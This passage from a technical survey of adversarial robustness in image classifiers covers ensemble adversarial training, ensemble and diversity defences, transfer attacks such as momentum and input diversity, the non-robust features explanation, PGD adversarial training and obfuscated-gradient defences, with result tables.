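$$\mathrm{disc}_{\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}, \mathcal{A}^*) = \frac{d_1 + \dots + d_k}{k}, \qquad d_i = \sup_{f, g \in \mathcal{H}} \left| a_i(f, g) - a_*(f, g) \right|$$

Here $a_i(f, g)$ is the share of examples from training attack $\mathcal{A}_i$ on which two networks, $f$ and $g$, give the same answer, and $a_*(f, g)$ is that share for the future attack. Each $d_i$ is the largest gap between the two shares for any pair of networks, and the discrepancy is the average of these gaps. Roughly, it is small if networks would rank in much the same order of robustness against the training attacks as against the future attack.

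Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1, the training loss is 0.10, the discrepancy is 0.15 and there is plenty of data. The expected loss under the future attack is at most about 0.25. With a discrepancy of 0.90, the limit would be 1.00, which is no guarantee because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. Tramèr and colleagues don't estimate the discrepancy for ImageNet. It depends on the worst pair, so it may be large for flexible networks.

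The theorem therefore covers only future attackers who are not much stronger, on average, than those used in training. It gives no useful guarantee against a white-box attacker, or against someone who finds a much better way to make examples transfer. Stronger guarantees seemed infeasible for ImageNet, so Tramèr and colleagues relied on experiments.

### Results on ImageNet

They tested the trained networks with attacks from three architectures not used in training: Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet and a 101-layer ResNet. They ran five attacks on each of these and on all three together, for 20 in total. The last column gives the highest error rate that any of the 20 caused with a budget of 16/256. All figures are error rates in per cent.

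| Network and training | Clean images | White-box single step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, own examples only | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3, two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3, three fixed networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, own examples only | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
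| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed networks | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

Borrowing adversarial examples lowered the highest error rate on transferred examples from 40.8% to 33.4% for Inception v3 and from 34.5% to 27.0% for Inception ResNet v2. It also raised the error rate on clean images, by up to 2.2 percentage points for Inception v3 and 0.4 for Inception ResNet v2.

Adding a third fixed network to the training of Inception v3 hardly helped against transferred attacks, and it raised the white-box single-step error from 30.0% to 43.3%. The share of adversarial examples generated from Inception v3 itself fell from a third to a quarter. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from separating the attack from the network being trained, and that a greater variety of source networks adds little.

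White-box attacks with a random first step or many gradient steps succeeded about as often as they had against the earlier networks. Training had made the gradients more informative but had not removed the adversarial examples they lead to. Tramèr and colleagues thought this weakness mattered less against black-box attackers, because these attacks transferred poorly. The strongest transferred attack in their tests was plain FGSM, and attacking all three outside networks together worked no better than attacking them one at a time.

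The tests didn't include attackers who query the target. If the target reports its confidence in each class, an attacker could estimate the target's gradient from many queries and then use R+FGSM without seeing the parameters.

### Mixed results on MNIST

On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained two new versions of each of their four architectures. One borrowed from a single fixed network of the same architecture, and the other from three networks of different architectures. They attacked each version with 12 transferred attacks, computed on newly trained copies of all four architectures. These are the highest error rates, in per cent:

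| Architecture | Own examples only | One fixed network | Three fixed networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.8 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| B | 8.9 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| C | 29.3 | 17.2 | 14.5 |
| D | 32.5 | 38.6 | 29.8 |

The error rate of model C, which had shown severe masking, fell by half, while model B, which had shown no masking because of its input dropout, improved little. This is what we would expect if the method works mainly by reducing masking.

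The results for D are harder to explain. Borrowing from one fixed network raised its worst error rate by six points and its average over the 12 attacks from 23.5% to 28.0%. With three fixed networks, the average fell to 15.6%. D is a plain stack of fully connected layers, and Tramèr and colleagues found its loss to be nearly linear, so it had less masking to remove. That could explain a small benefit, but not why borrowing from one network made D worse. The method helped D only when the examples came from several networks, though using several had made little difference on ImageNet.

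### The NIPS 2017 competition

The method soon faced attacks that its inventors hadn't chosen. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain organised for NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Teams submitted attacks and defences as programs. The organisers ran every attack on a new set of ImageNet-style photographs, with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255, and then ran every defence on the results. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks.

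Tramèr and colleagues entered their Inception ResNet v2 and placed first out of 70 in the first development round, scoring 95.3% to the runner-up's 89.9%. The photographs were easy to classify, and the network scored 97.9% on the unmodified versions. They then published the network, so other teams could build on it or use its gradients to compute attacks.

The final had 107 defences and 156 attacks. The organisers also worked out each defence's accuracy under whichever attack harmed it most:

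| Defence | Place | Average accuracy | Accuracy under worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Published network, used alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The second-placed team randomly resized and padded each image, fed 30 such versions to the published network and averaged its predictions. Moraes randomly perturbed each image before feeding it to the same network. No other defence had such a high worst-case score.

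Tramèr and colleagues point out that defences built on ensemble adversarial training did better than the winner against their worst attacks, but the winner had used ensemble adversarial training too. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the winning entry as four classifiers, two of them from ensemble adversarial training, each behind a network trained to remove perturbations. The published network alone scored only 1.9% against its worst attack, so the random changes that Moraes made to the input must account for much of the 53.6%. Attackers had the network's parameters but presumably didn't know about those changes, and an attacker who did might have lowered the score further.

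The fourth-place team measured how much the choice of source networks mattered. The published network had an error rate of 24% on examples computed on seven ordinary networks, and 94% on examples computed on four adversarially trained networks, one of which was the published network itself. Attacks that didn't need the defender's parameters also improved after the contest, and *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reports an average success rate of 73.0% against the top defences and the official baselines.

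### Defences that combine several networks

Ensemble adversarial training uses other networks only during training and produces a single classifier. A different approach keeps several networks and combines their predictions, so an attacker has to fool most of them with the same perturbation.

Voting among several networks helps only if they make different mistakes. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if networks fail independently, the chance that a majority vote fails falls exponentially as their number grows. Suppose an attack fools each of five networks 20% of the time. It fools a majority of them only 5.8% of the time if the failures are independent, but 20% of the time if all five fail on the same images. The theorem still gives a useful limit when the failures are weakly correlated, but adversarial examples often transfer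 between networks, and a white-box attacker can search for a perturbation that fools them all.

In 2017, He, Wei and colleagues, in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three combinations of weak defences against attacks designed for each combination. The attacks succeeded on every image, so they compared how large the perturbations had to be, measured as straight-line distance:

- Feature squeezing compares a network's outputs on the original image, a version with fewer colour levels and a smoothed version, and rejects the image if they differ too much. On CIFAR-10, attacks needed an average change of 0.21 without a defence, 0.95 against the reduction in colours alone and 0.60 against the combination. The combination was easier to beat than its strongest part.
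- An ensemble of specialists adds networks that each distinguish only some of the classes. On MNIST, it increased the necessary change by 6%.
- A group of three separately invented detectors rejects an image if any one of them flags it. On CIFAR-10, it increased the necessary change from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still imperceptible.

The detectors shared weaknesses. Examples that He and colleagues designed to evade one detector also evaded another 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

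### How attackers broke the diversity defence

If shared weaknesses are the problem, one answer is to train the networks to differ. In 2019, Tianyu Pang and colleagues proposed a method called ADP (adaptive diversity promoting), which trains a group of networks $f_1, \dots, f_M$ with the loss

$$\sum_{m} L_{CE}(f_m(x), y) \;-\; \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(f(x)) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{Vol}^2\left(\{f_m^{\setminus y}(x)\}\right)$$

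The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of each network. The entropy term, $\mathcal{H}$, rewards spreading the group's combined probabilities across classes. The volume term leaves out the leading class and rewards differences between the probabilities that the networks assign to the rest. Training should therefore lead the networks to predict the same correct class but assign different probabilities to the incorrect ones.

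The method's inventors reported an accuracy of 48% on CIFAR-10 under white-box attacks with a budget of 0.01. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, were suspicious of the original tests. At a budget of 0.02, the group had seemed more robust than a leading adversarially trained network, which was unlikely. The multi-step attacks had also used only 10 steps of one-tenth of the budget each, so they might have stopped before finding the worst perturbations. They strengthened the attack in stages:

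| Change to the attack | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

The additional attack starts from a heavily altered image that the group already misclassifies. It then follows the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image until the change is within the allowed budget. Most of the apparent robustness had disappeared before this attack was used, just from running PGD for longer and with larger steps.

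The same survey weakened all 13 defences it examined, including two other group defences that did little better. In one, each network made a different yes-or-no prediction about the class, and the predictions together formed a code for the label. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% with a budget of 0.031, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reduced this to under 5%, partly by removing calculations that made the gradients numerically unstable. The other defence took a majority vote among networks with different levels of numerical precision. PGD on the average of their predictions reduced its accuracy to 1.5% at the same budget.

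### Training networks to have different weaknesses

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) argues that earlier methods encouraged the wrong kind of diversity. Networks trained on the same data tend to rely on the same non-robust features. These are patterns that help predict the label, but people can't interpret them and small perturbations can change them. Two networks may assign different probabilities to the wrong classes and still share this vulnerability.

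DVERGE tries to separate the vulnerabilities themselves. Take a photograph of a cat, $x_s$, and one of a truck, $x$. The training program searches for a slightly altered cat that produces nearly the same response as the truck in one hidden layer, $l$, of network $j$:

$$x'_j = \arg\min_z \|f_j^l(z) - f_j^l(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Network $j$ tends to classify the result as a truck, though a person still sees a cat. The program then trains every other network in the group to label it a cat. The networks take turns as the source, so all of them keep changing, unlike the fixed sources in ensemble adversarial training.

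In groups of three networks trained with DVERGE, only 3–6% of the examples that fooled one network also fooled another. With ADP, 60–70% did. With GAL, which pushes the networks' input gradients in different directions, over 80% of examples transferred between two of the three networks.

The table compares groups of eight networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, about 8/255. In the transfer tests, an image counts as correct only if the group classifies all 30 adversarial versions of it correctly. A dash means Yang and colleagues give no figure.

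| Training | Clean accuracy | Transfer from ordinary groups | Transfer from groups with the same defence | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | – | 0% |
| ADP | 93.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| Multi-step adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | – | 48.9% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | – | 40.8% |

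DVERGE loses little clean accuracy and resists transferred attacks far better than ADP or GAL. But its accuracy under transferred attacks halves when the attacker trains a DVERGE group as a surrogate, and a white-box attack fools it on nearly nine images in ten. Yang and colleagues expected this weakness, because the method spreads vulnerabilities among the networks without removing them. Adding multi-step adversarial training raises white-box accuracy to 40.8%, still below what adversarial training alone achieves.

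Even these white-box figures may be too high. *MORA* (2022) explains that an ordinary attack adds up the gradients of all the networks, which can conflict when the networks are diverse. Its attack adjusts the weight on each network as it runs. Against this attack, most ensemble defences had accuracy at or near zero on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.02.

### Work since 2025

The term "ensemble adversarial training" has since broadened. *Learning from Peers* (2025) uses it for methods that train several networks together to make their outputs more diverse or reduce transfer between them. ADP, GAL and DVERGE remain standard references, and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) discusses all three.

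*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that most methods of this kind either need a lot of computation or considerably reduce accuracy. A network is harder to fool if its output can't change quickly as the input changes, but the paper found that imposing this limit on every network made them more alike, so more adversarial examples transferred between them. The paper's training method, LOTOS, reduces this transfer and improves robustness to black-box attacks.

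Some researchers use certification, which proves that no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction on a given input. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, trained MNIST networks to protect different sets of digits and averaged their outputs. They certified 72.7% of test images for a single network trained to protect all the digits, 78.1% for a group of two and 85.6% for a group of ten. A stronger attack can't overturn these results, but the calculations were too demanding to extend beyond MNIST. *CEAR* (2026) combines certification with training that makes the networks more diverse, and reports certified protection against larger perturbations than earlier ensembles achieved.

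## Why did stronger transfer attacks overtake ensemble adversarial training?

Ensemble adversarial training did well in 2017 partly because multi-step attacks transferred poorly. Researchers then found several ways to make them transfer better. By April 2020, the best transfer attack had reduced the accuracy of the most robust ensemble-trained ImageNet network to 22%.

### Why perturbations transfer

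*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn the same fragile patterns from the data.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled −1 and +1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label $y$, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

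$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

A made-up case, modelled on one that they analyse, shows how a feature can be both predictive and fragile. Each input has two independent values. In class +1, the first averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. In class −1, the averages are −1 and −0.1. The two values are equally good guides to the class, because each average lies one standard deviation from zero. The most accurate classifier weights each value by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 0.1/0.01 = 10:

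$$\text{score} = x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

A typical input from class +1 scores 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. An attacker who may change each value by 0.2 can lower the first to 0.8 and the second to −0.1. The score then falls to −0.2 and the classifier gets the input wrong, although only the second value now points to the wrong class.

A fresh sample of the same data will have nearly the same averages and variances, so another classifier trained on it will learn nearly the same weights. The same perturbation will fool both classifiers.

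Ilyas and colleagues also prove that adversarial training in a setting like this leaves the learned averages unchanged but increases the learned variances, as if the data were noisier than they are. The proof assumes an attacker limited by straight-line distance. If training added 0.1 to each variance, both weights would become 0.91. The attack above would then lower a typical score only from 1.0 to 0.64, and the classifier would still be right.

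### Training on images with the wrong labels

To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which the labels matched only the fragile patterns. They chose a target class for each image, perturbed the image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to that class, and changed its label to the target. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on unmodified images with correct labels.

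| Training data | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the networks learned a good deal from images that looked mislabelled. With random targets, some of their accuracy could have come from robust features, because the perturbation may change those slightly too. Gabriel Goh measured this effect and found that it could account for a small amount of the accuracy.

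The fixed rule removes that doubt. If it labels every dog as a cat, a network that relies on shape will call ordinary dogs cats, which lowers its test score. The 43.7% must therefore come from the fragile patterns, which the network learned even though the visible shapes also predicted the labels in its training set.

Ilyas and colleagues then did the reverse, using an adversarially trained network to filter out the fragile patterns. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until it produced almost the same activations in the network's last hidden layer as the original. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a network with good accuracy and some robustness. When they used an ordinary network as the filter, the network trained on the resulting images had good accuracy but almost no robustness.

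Ilyas and colleagues also connected fragile features to transfer. They trained five architectures on fixed-rule images whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Five architectures is a small sample, but a result from Preetum Nakkiran also supports the link. He constructed perturbations that don't transfer, and found that a network can't learn to classify ordinary images from them. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single network, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragile features needn't be the only cause of adversarial examples.

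*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that several research groups, including some that were sceptical at first, replicated and extended the findings. There are still other explanations. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) list ten main theories of transfer, including similar gradients and similar decision boundaries, and note that researchers often tested them on undefended targets with large budgets. The theories overlap, since networks that rely on the same features tend to have similar gradients.

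### Making multi-step attacks transfer

On this account, a perturbation transfers if it changes features that the surrogate shares with the target. A multi-step attack can overfit to the surrogate by using much of its perturbation budget on features specific to that model. Four improvements published between 2018 and 2020 reduce this overfitting in different ways.

**Momentum.** Dong and colleagues (2018) kept a running total of the gradients and moved in the direction of the total:

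$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the surrogate's parameters, and $\mu$ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Dividing by the norm stops one large gradient from dominating. Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel is 3, −1, 3 and −1 over four steps. A plain multi-step attack moves the pixel up, down, up and down, which leaves it where it began. With $\mu = 1$, the running totals are 3, 2, 5 and 4, so the pixel moves up every time. The running total keeps brief reversals from changing the pixel's direction, and such reversals are more likely to reflect local features specific to the surrogate.

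*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) proposed resizing the image at random and padding it to a fixed size before computing each gradient. A perturbation that depends on the exact position of a few pixels will fail on many resized versions, so the attack has to find one that works more generally.

**Translation invariance.** In 2019, Dong and colleagues looked for a perturbation that would work on many slightly shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow, so they blurred a single gradient instead, which requires almost no extra computation. If a network responds to a shifted image almost as it does to the original, the gradient for the shifted copy is nearly a shifted version of the original gradient, so blurring the original gradient gives nearly the same result as averaging the gradients over all the shifts.

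**Skip connections.** Wu and colleagues (2020) changed how the gradient travels back through the surrogate. In a residual network such as ResNet-50, each block adds the result of a calculation, $f_i$, to its input, and the input also passes straight through by a skip connection:

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + f_i(z_i), \qquad \frac{\partial z_{i+1}}{\partial z_i} = 1 + f_i'(z_i) \;\longrightarrow\; 1 + \gamma f_i'(z_i)$$

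Their attack multiplies the second part of the gradient by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 at each block, so the reduction compounds. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a route through the calculations in ten successive blocks keeps about a thousandth of its original weight, while the route through the skip connections keeps all of it. This doesn't change the surrogate's predictions, but it makes the perturbation depend less on the calculations inside the surrogate's blocks.

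### The fall to 22%

Random resizing, combined with momentum and several surrogates, soon defeated the top defences from the 2017 competition most of the time.

In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues added a note to their paper reporting that the attack by Wu and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the paper's most robust ImageNet network to 22% with a budget of 16/255. The strongest transferred attack in the original tests had left it with 73%. They also revised their summary to credit the method with "stronger" rather than "strong" robustness to black-box attacks.

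In their note, Tramèr and colleagues say that ensemble adversarial training is still better than no defence against the newer attacks. But these attacks were much stronger than the single-step ones used in training, so the method's theoretical guarantee didn't cover them. Adversarial training with multi-step attacks had meanwhile become practical on ImageNet, and Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that this training superseded their results.

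### A benchmark of more than 100 attacks

Researchers have continued to improve transfer attacks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, review more than 100 of them and compare many under the same conditions. They use 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255, and compute most of the adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50.

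The table shows the percentage of images that each target misclassifies. VGG-16 is an older image classifier, and Swin is a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture from ResNet-50. The team that won the 2017 competition developed the denoiser defence. The resizing, translation and skip-connection attacks all include momentum.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Swin | Denoiser | Adversarially trained network |
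|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6 | 19.4 | 8.8 | 40.0 |
| Plain multi-step | 36.5 | 15.7 | 5.9 | 39.7 |
| Momentum | 57.9 | 28.1 | 17.9 | 40.6 |
| Random resizing | 71.0 | 45.3 | 42.0 | 41.4 |
| Translation invariance | 57.9 | 19.0 | 25.4 | 41.7 |
| Skip connections | 73.2 | 41.9 | 25.3 | 41.3 |
| GRA | 84.6 | 70.9 | 73.6 | 49.7 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 96.3 | 98.1 | 60.9 |
| DRA | 96.8 | 86.4 | 93.2 | 70.8 |

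The plain multi-step attack fools the surrogate 99.6% of the time but transfers worse than FGSM, as in the earlier experiments. Adding momentum makes it transfer better than FGSM. Translation invariance strengthens the attack against the denoiser but weakens it against Swin, so success against ordinary networks is a poor predictor of success against defences.

GRA, the gradient relevance attack, averages gradients from several points near the current image and takes smaller steps where their signs keep changing. Many of the best recent attacks similarly look for a broad region of high loss, where a perturbation is more likely to keep working on a different network. OPS goes further by applying many image transformations and random perturbations before combining the gradients. It fools the denoiser on nearly every image, while FGSM fooled it on fewer than one in ten.

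Using several surrogates together brought no benefit in the tests by Tramèr and colleagues, but it now helps a great deal. In the 2026 tests, computing the momentum attack on four ordinary networks instead of one raised its success on Swin from 28.1% to 65.3%.

Progress has been uneven, partly because researchers often compared new attacks with weak ones. Variance tuning, an attack that steadies the gradient using nearby points, averages 52.7% across the benchmark's 13 models. Two later attacks average only 36.3% and 39.9%.

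### What the adversarially trained network resists

FGSM is less effective against the adversarially trained network than against Swin, even though its success rate in the table is twice as high. Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, including those that the network would get wrong without an attack, and the adversarially trained network makes many more such mistakes.

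That network comes from *Fast is better than free*, which reports clean error rates of 39.1% and 44.6% for ImageNet networks trained with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. On the benchmark's photographs, the clean error is probably about 39%, since the weakest attacks score between 38% and 40%. FGSM therefore adds almost nothing to this error. GRA adds about 11 percentage points, so it fools the network on roughly one in six of the images it would otherwise classify correctly.

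Swin's clean error is probably below 9%, because one attack in the benchmark scores only 8.4% against it. So GRA makes Swin misclassify about 70% of the images it would otherwise get right.

Targeted attacks, which are meant to produce a particular wrong answer, give a clearer comparison because a network's ordinary mistakes rarely match the attacker's chosen class. The L2T attack, which learns which image transformations to combine at each step, succeeds 84.3% of the time on Swin and 0.2% on the adversarially trained network. OPS is an exception, succeeding on the adversarially trained network 45.2% of the time.

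The attacks also use at least four times the budget that the network trained with. White-box PGD at just the training budget cuts the two versions' accuracy to 43.4% and 30.2%. Perturbations that fool this network therefore exist, but attacks crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50 mostly fail to find them.

We would expect this if adversarial training makes a network rely less on fragile features. An attack built on an ordinary surrogate mainly changes those features, which does little harm to a target that gives them less weight. DRA, the most successful attack in the table against the adversarially trained network, fine-tunes the ResNet-50 surrogate so that its gradients better reflect which changes make an image more or less typical of its class. It fools the adversarially trained network on about half of the images that the network would otherwise classify correctly.

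### Adversarially trained surrogates

An attacker can also use a surrogate that has been through adversarial training. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet and compared them with ordinary versions. For the transfer tests, they chose four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, using both versions of each. Their attack combines momentum with gradients averaged over copies of the image at different brightness levels. These are the targets' average accuracies on 2,000 images, with an attack budget of 16/255:

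| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The adversarially trained convolutional networks in the collection have clean accuracies of 57% to 69%. They keep most of that accuracy against adversarial examples made on an ordinarily trained surrogate, but lose most of it when the surrogate is also adversarially trained. The pattern holds across architectures, and transfer is strongest between adversarially trained convolutional networks, where the target's accuracy falls to 9.0%.

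Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks share features that also matter to people. In their example, such a network's prediction depended on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary network's depended more on feather texture and the background. A perturbation that disrupts the shared features is likely to affect many networks. A single example is weak evidence, but the idea fits the results of Ilyas and colleagues.

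In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates produced weaker examples than ordinary ones, the opposite of what Awad and colleagues later found. Gradient masking in the 2017 surrogates probably explains the difference, since Awad and colleagues used a training method that gives some real resistance to PGD.

The 13.2% is weak evidence of how well adversarial training works within its intended threat model. In the new study, Awad and colleagues trained their networks with a budget of 2/255, but the attack was eight times as large. White-box PGD reduces the networks' accuracy to between about 3% and 13% with a budget of only 5/255. At 2/255, it leaves nearly all of them above 25%, and a transferred attack would normally do less damage.

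Both kinds of surrogate used the same attack and budget, so comparing them still shows that adversarially trained surrogates are better for large perturbations. Awad and colleagues also warn that widespread adversarial training could make networks more vulnerable as a group, but their experiment doesn't test this at the budgets the defences were designed for.

Djilani and colleagues provide some evidence at a smaller budget of 4/255, the standard for comparing robust ImageNet networks. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's prediction, so mistakes on unaltered images don't inflate the results. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded 87.39% of the time against an ordinary network but only 2.17% against an adversarially trained one from 2020.

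Robust surrogates raised the attacks' success rate in these tests by an average of 6.49 percentage points. One method adjusts the weight on each surrogate according to the target's answers to queries, and its success rate against the most robust networks rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. An attacker at this budget does better with a robust surrogate, but the best defences still stop most of the attacks.

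## Does training against stronger attacks close the hole?

Training on multi-step attacks closes the hole left by single-step training, because one misleading gradient is no longer enough to make the attack fail. Networks trained this way have withstood tests that broke almost every rival defence, but the best-known one still misclassifies more than half of CIFAR-10's test images when an attacker uses the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

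### The training loop

Multi-step adversarial training generates its training examples with projected gradient descent (PGD) instead of FGSM. Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked images, whereas earlier methods had mixed in clean ones. They ran 40 PGD steps per image on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10, where each step had size 2/255 and the perturbation was limited to 8/255. Each image needs only one random start per pass through the data, because every pass uses a new one.

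Each update with this method takes eight gradient computations on CIFAR-10 and 41 on MNIST, compared with two for FGSM training, so researchers later went back to looking for single-step substitutes.

### Danskin's theorem

Updating the parameters can change which perturbation is the worst. Danskin's theorem states when the program may ignore this. For a single image, let $\phi(\theta)$ be the worst-case loss, and suppose that exactly one perturbation, $\delta^*$, attains it. Then

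$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y), \qquad \nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y)$$

so the program can hold the worst perturbation fixed and differentiate the loss there. Suppose there are two harmful perturbations within the budget, A with a loss of 3 and B with a loss of 2. After a small enough update, A is still the worse of the two, so lowering the loss at A lowers the worst-case loss. If the attack finds only B, the update lowers the loss at B, while the loss at A may rise unnoticed.

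The theorem requires a loss that changes smoothly with the parameters, but the standard building blocks of these networks have kinks. Mądry and colleagues reply that the kinks occupy a vanishingly small share of the space, so training should never land exactly on one. The theorem also requires the true maximum, but PGD finds only local ones. They reply that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it, so each update makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. This guarantee is weaker because the attack may still find one local maximum and miss another.

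To test whether PGD often misses perturbations with much higher loss, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The resulting perturbations were nearly perpendicular to one another, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients will do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to resist PGD will therefore resist all such attackers. They accept that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. Repeating PGD can't rule these out, so the conjecture needed testing with other attacks.

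### First results, and the role of network size

Mądry and colleagues trained two sizes of network on CIFAR-10, one with layers ten times as wide as the other. The table shows accuracy in per cent with a budget of 8/255. The R+FGSM attack takes a random step before its gradient step.

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | R+FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary | 92.7 | 27.5 | 19.6 | 0.8 |
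| Narrow, FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 90.4 | 0.0 |
| Narrow, PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 55.9 | 43.7 |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 3.5 |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 60.3 | 45.8 |

The networks trained with FGSM classify FGSM-attacked images better than clean ones, which is label leaking again, and PGD fools them every time. R+FGSM exposed the masking on ImageNet but does not expose it at all here. On the PGD-trained networks, the random step makes R+FGSM weaker than FGSM, as expected if the gradient at the image is a good guide to which changes raise the loss.

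Adversarial examples made on other networks were also weaker than those made directly on the target network. The wide PGD-trained network kept 64.2% accuracy against PGD examples from an independently trained copy of itself, and 86.0% against examples from an ordinary network. Transferred attacks are normally weaker than direct ones, but single-step training on ImageNet had produced the reverse.

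A larger network can represent the more complicated boundary between classes that robustness requires. On MNIST, the smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate. On CIFAR-10, widening the network raised accuracy on clean images by eight points but accuracy under attack by only two, so size alone was not going to make networks robust.

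The main MNIST network did much better. It classified 98.8% of clean images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the original tests, which ran 100 steps of PGD from 20 starting points. Mądry and colleagues published networks for both datasets and invited others to attack them.

### Nine defences under attack

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed, without proof, to resist white-box attacks. (The researchers left out ensemble adversarial training, which appeared at the same conference, because it claimed only black-box robustness.) Seven of the nine relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that comes from the defence's design instead of emerging during training. The researchers broke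 six of these seven completely and the other partly, using perturbations no larger than each defence had claimed to withstand.

Different designs spoiled the gradient in different ways, and each needed its own remedy:

- **Thermometer encoding** replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The code jumps from one value to the next, so it has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding forwards and used a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a claimed 50% to 0%.
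- **Random resizing and padding**, the idea behind the second-placed entry in the 2017 competition, makes the gradient change from one run to the next. Averaging the gradient over many random versions reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 32.8% to 0%.
- **PixelDefend** cleans each image with a generative model before classifying it. The calculation is so long that the gradient fades away on its way back. Treating the cleaning step as if it did nothing, for the purpose of the gradient only, cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46% to 9%.

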